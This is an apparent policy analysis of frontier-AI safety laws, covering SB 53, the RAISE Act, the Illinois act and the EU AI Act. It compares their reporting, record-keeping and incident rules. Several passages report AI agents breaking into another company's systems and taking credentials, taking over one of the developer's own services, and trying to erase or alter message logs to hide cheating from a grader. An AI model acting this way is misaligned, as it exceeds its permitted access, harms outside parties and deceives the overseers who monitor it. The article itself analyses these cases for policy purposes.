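SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an archived copy of the law. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which it can include in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

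New York and Illinois copied most of this, often word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers. The Illinois law does both.

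Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The EU's code of practice, published a month earlier, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce risk.

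| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |
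| Changed framework | Public within 30 days, with reasons | Public within 30 days, with reasons | Public within 30 days, with reasons | To the AI Office within 5 working days, with a dated list of changes |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | Every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule | Part of the report on the model |
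| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Records kept | Redacted text, 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years; audit report while the model is in use plus 5 years | 10 years after release |
| Highest fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

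The incident deadlines also start at different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a developer that investigates slowly can delay its report without breaking the rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. The Illinois deadline works the same way.

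The federal arrangement is much harder to describe. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that it amounted to licensing, because the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what developers hand over or how long anyone keeps it. A developer that lied to federal officials could still be prosecuted under a much older law, which allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to the government.

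### What must be ready by release day

Some explanations that developers gave for missing reports in 2025 would not work under SB 53. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", but under the law a developer has deployed a model once it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", but the law defines a frontier model by computing power, although outsiders seldom know how much a developer used.

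It is less clear whether OpenAI's Pro versions need new reports. A developer must write a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change counts as substantial. GPT-5 Pro has the same weights as the ordinary model, so OpenAI could argue that it had not modified the model.

A developer has to summarise the results of its assessments by release day, so it can't leave all the testing until after release. The three state laws also require it to give its website address and list the languages the model supports, but none of them requires it to state when it ran the tests or when its executives chose the release date.

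### How the rules would treat late records

Suppose all these laws had applied to the invented developer that tested its model in March and released it on 10 April. In July an employee writes the missing test notes and dates them 8 March. If the developer then tells California that it followed its framework, and relies on the notes as proof, it risks a fine of up to $1 million for a false statement. The employee risks a felony charge, because California's penal code has long made it a felony to prepare an "ante-dated" record in order to pass it off as genuine in a legal inquiry.

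The penalty for backdating is severe enough, but SB 53 does little to help investigators detect it. The law requires developers to keep only the passages they redact from their published documents, so a developer that redacts nothing has no duty under SB 53 to keep its test notes, drafts or logs. The EU code is much better on this point because it requires signatories to keep detailed documentation for ten years.

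The employee who signed a favourable conclusion in February, before the tests began, may go unpunished, because the published sentence is true if the tests then go well. If they go badly and nobody corrects the sentence, the developer has made a false statement. All three state laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances, but reporting tests that nobody had run would be hard to call reasonable.

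The risk assessment of 2 April would satisfy every deadline in the table, even though it was written after executives had promised customers the release date. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", and it forbids developers from breaking their own frameworks. A developer that decides to deploy before reviewing its assessments may therefore be breaking the law. To prove this, the attorney general would need the February emails, which SB 53 does not require the developer to keep.

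An engineer who openly wrote up March results in May made an honest record, but the state laws have no rule about how to label it. If the developer adds the results to its system card in May, it doesn't have to mark or date the addition. The EU code would require the developer to number and date the new version and explain what changed. The states could copy this rule with almost no burden on developers.

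After the June incident, the developer adds a new test to its framework. The 30-day rule works well here because the developer has to publish its reasons with the change. But the developer doesn't have to leave the old version online, so outsiders need to save their own copy. The rule also covers only changes to the framework. Critics accused OpenAI of reinterpreting its framework to fit GPT-5.3-Codex, and a developer that reinterprets its framework without changing the wording might not have to notify anyone.

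The quarterly summaries of internal risk could easily become a formality. A developer has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, so a developer that makes none has nothing to send. In California, developers can also propose a slower schedule without the state's agreement.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law will do more than the other states' laws to get records written on time, because from 2028 someone will ask to see them every year. In the invented example about waiting, the developer starts writing on time once the chance of a request exceeds about 21%, so an auditor who examined a random quarter of its test records would be enough to make it do so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from making companies document their processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work.

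The audit confirms only that companies comply with "their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it, so a developer with a lax framework could pass easily. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying for security reasons. An auditor who can't take notes has no contemporaneous record of what they saw and will struggle to prove later that a file has changed. The state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

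### Why nobody had to report the break-in

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third requires catastrophic harm, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and took credentials, but they hurt nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion in damage.

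The fourth definition comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs. The law excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit that kind of deception, but this test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion may not apply. Somebody could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident under this definition. OpenAI could reply that the models were only trying to hide their cheating from an automated grader.

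The usual reading is that the break-in fell outside the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports the same about similar break-ins at Anthropic and Meta. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so on this reading their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied either.

The EU code would fit the break-in better. It specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and allows five days for a first report. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack, so it could plausibly have argued in Europe too that the rules didn't apply.

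### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

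OpenAI's proposed definition matters more than the extension to models in training. SB 53 already applies to a company that has only begun to train a large enough model, and its reporting duty doesn't depend on release. The break-in fell outside that duty mainly because it did too little harm. Under OpenAI's definition, an incident could be reportable even if nobody was injured. But the definition covers only attacks on outsiders. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff were dealing with agents that had taken over one of the company's own services, and that warning apparently still wouldn't have been reportable.

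People who had followed OpenAI's lobbying were sceptical. The company had opposed California's first AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. According to The Next Web, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI called itself a supporter. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

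OpenAI was also requesting a rule that would add little to its own costs, since it had announced three days earlier that it would monitor its more capable models during training and testing. A company that already pays for a safeguard gains an advantage when its rivals have to pay for it too. But OpenAI would gain that advantage from a good rule as well, so legislators can't use its motives to decide whether to adopt this one.

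Lawmakers had little time to do so, because the session ended on 31 August. Before then they passed SB 813, the bill on optional AI verifiers. Pho (2026) reported on 9 September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

The law's yearly review may not close the gap either. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

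### The case against heavier duties

Every new duty takes staff and money, which large companies can spare more easily. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, accepted that the protections OpenAI proposed might be necessary but said they could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made the same point to California's governor in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

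The cost objection is weak against the present laws. A start-up with $20 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, whatever model it trains. If the model is above the computing threshold, the start-up must provide a basic report at release and report critical incidents, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers. The revenue limit creates a different problem, because a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and avoid most of the duties. The cost objection would be stronger if legislators extended continuous monitoring to smaller developers. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

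A second worry is that developers will word their records to limit legal risk. General Motors taught its engineers to avoid the word "defect", and a ban on misleading statements could similarly encourage developers to be vague. A statement such as "we apply appropriate safeguards" contains almost nothing that anyone could prove false. But the exception for honest and reasonable statements should reassure an engineer who records a fear that later proves groundless. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are also exempt from public-records requests, which makes it easier for developers to be frank with the state.

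These protections probably won't stop lawyers from softening published documents, so the law has to specify how much detail developers must give. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which gives a regulator more to enforce. A bill introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would go further and have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks.

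Rules on AI also go out of date quickly. SB 53's definition of an incident was obsolete within seven months of taking effect. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the 10^26 threshold may become as dangerous as one above it is today. New York has partly addressed this problem by giving the same state office the power to write regulations, including new requirements for information after an incident. Officials can change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a law, but not always fast enough. Under the May bill, they would have until July 2028 to set the minimum standards, and developers will probably have replaced their leading models several times by then.

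These objections don't apply to simple rules about records. A duty to keep test logs for five years, or to date every change to a system card, would place little burden on developers and would make sense for almost any future model.

### Enforcement so far

The fines in the state laws are small for the companies they cover. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's legislators considered a maximum of $10 million before lowering it, according to an analysis for the Legislature. The limit applies to each violation, so a developer can owe more than one fine, but developers probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fines.

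The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, and it can fine a developer that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so a fine by early December would have been unusually quick.

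The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Only the Illinois attorney general will be able to enforce that state's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Senate-passed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's records lists a missed audit among the violations that can lead to a fine.

California has gone furthest. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and later served an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The lawsuit blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI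 over hacking risks*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim that doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so the state can pursue it even if OpenAI had no duty to report. To show that the break-in was foreseeable, the state will need records of what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July. OpenAI has already published some of the evidence. In August it wrote that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which a plaintiff could quote. Other developers may decide to admit less after an incident, because the accounts they publish have no protection like the one that keeps American air-accident reports out of damages suits.

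California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by January 2027. The summary will cover only incidents that meet the law's definition, so it could list none even if there were several more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.
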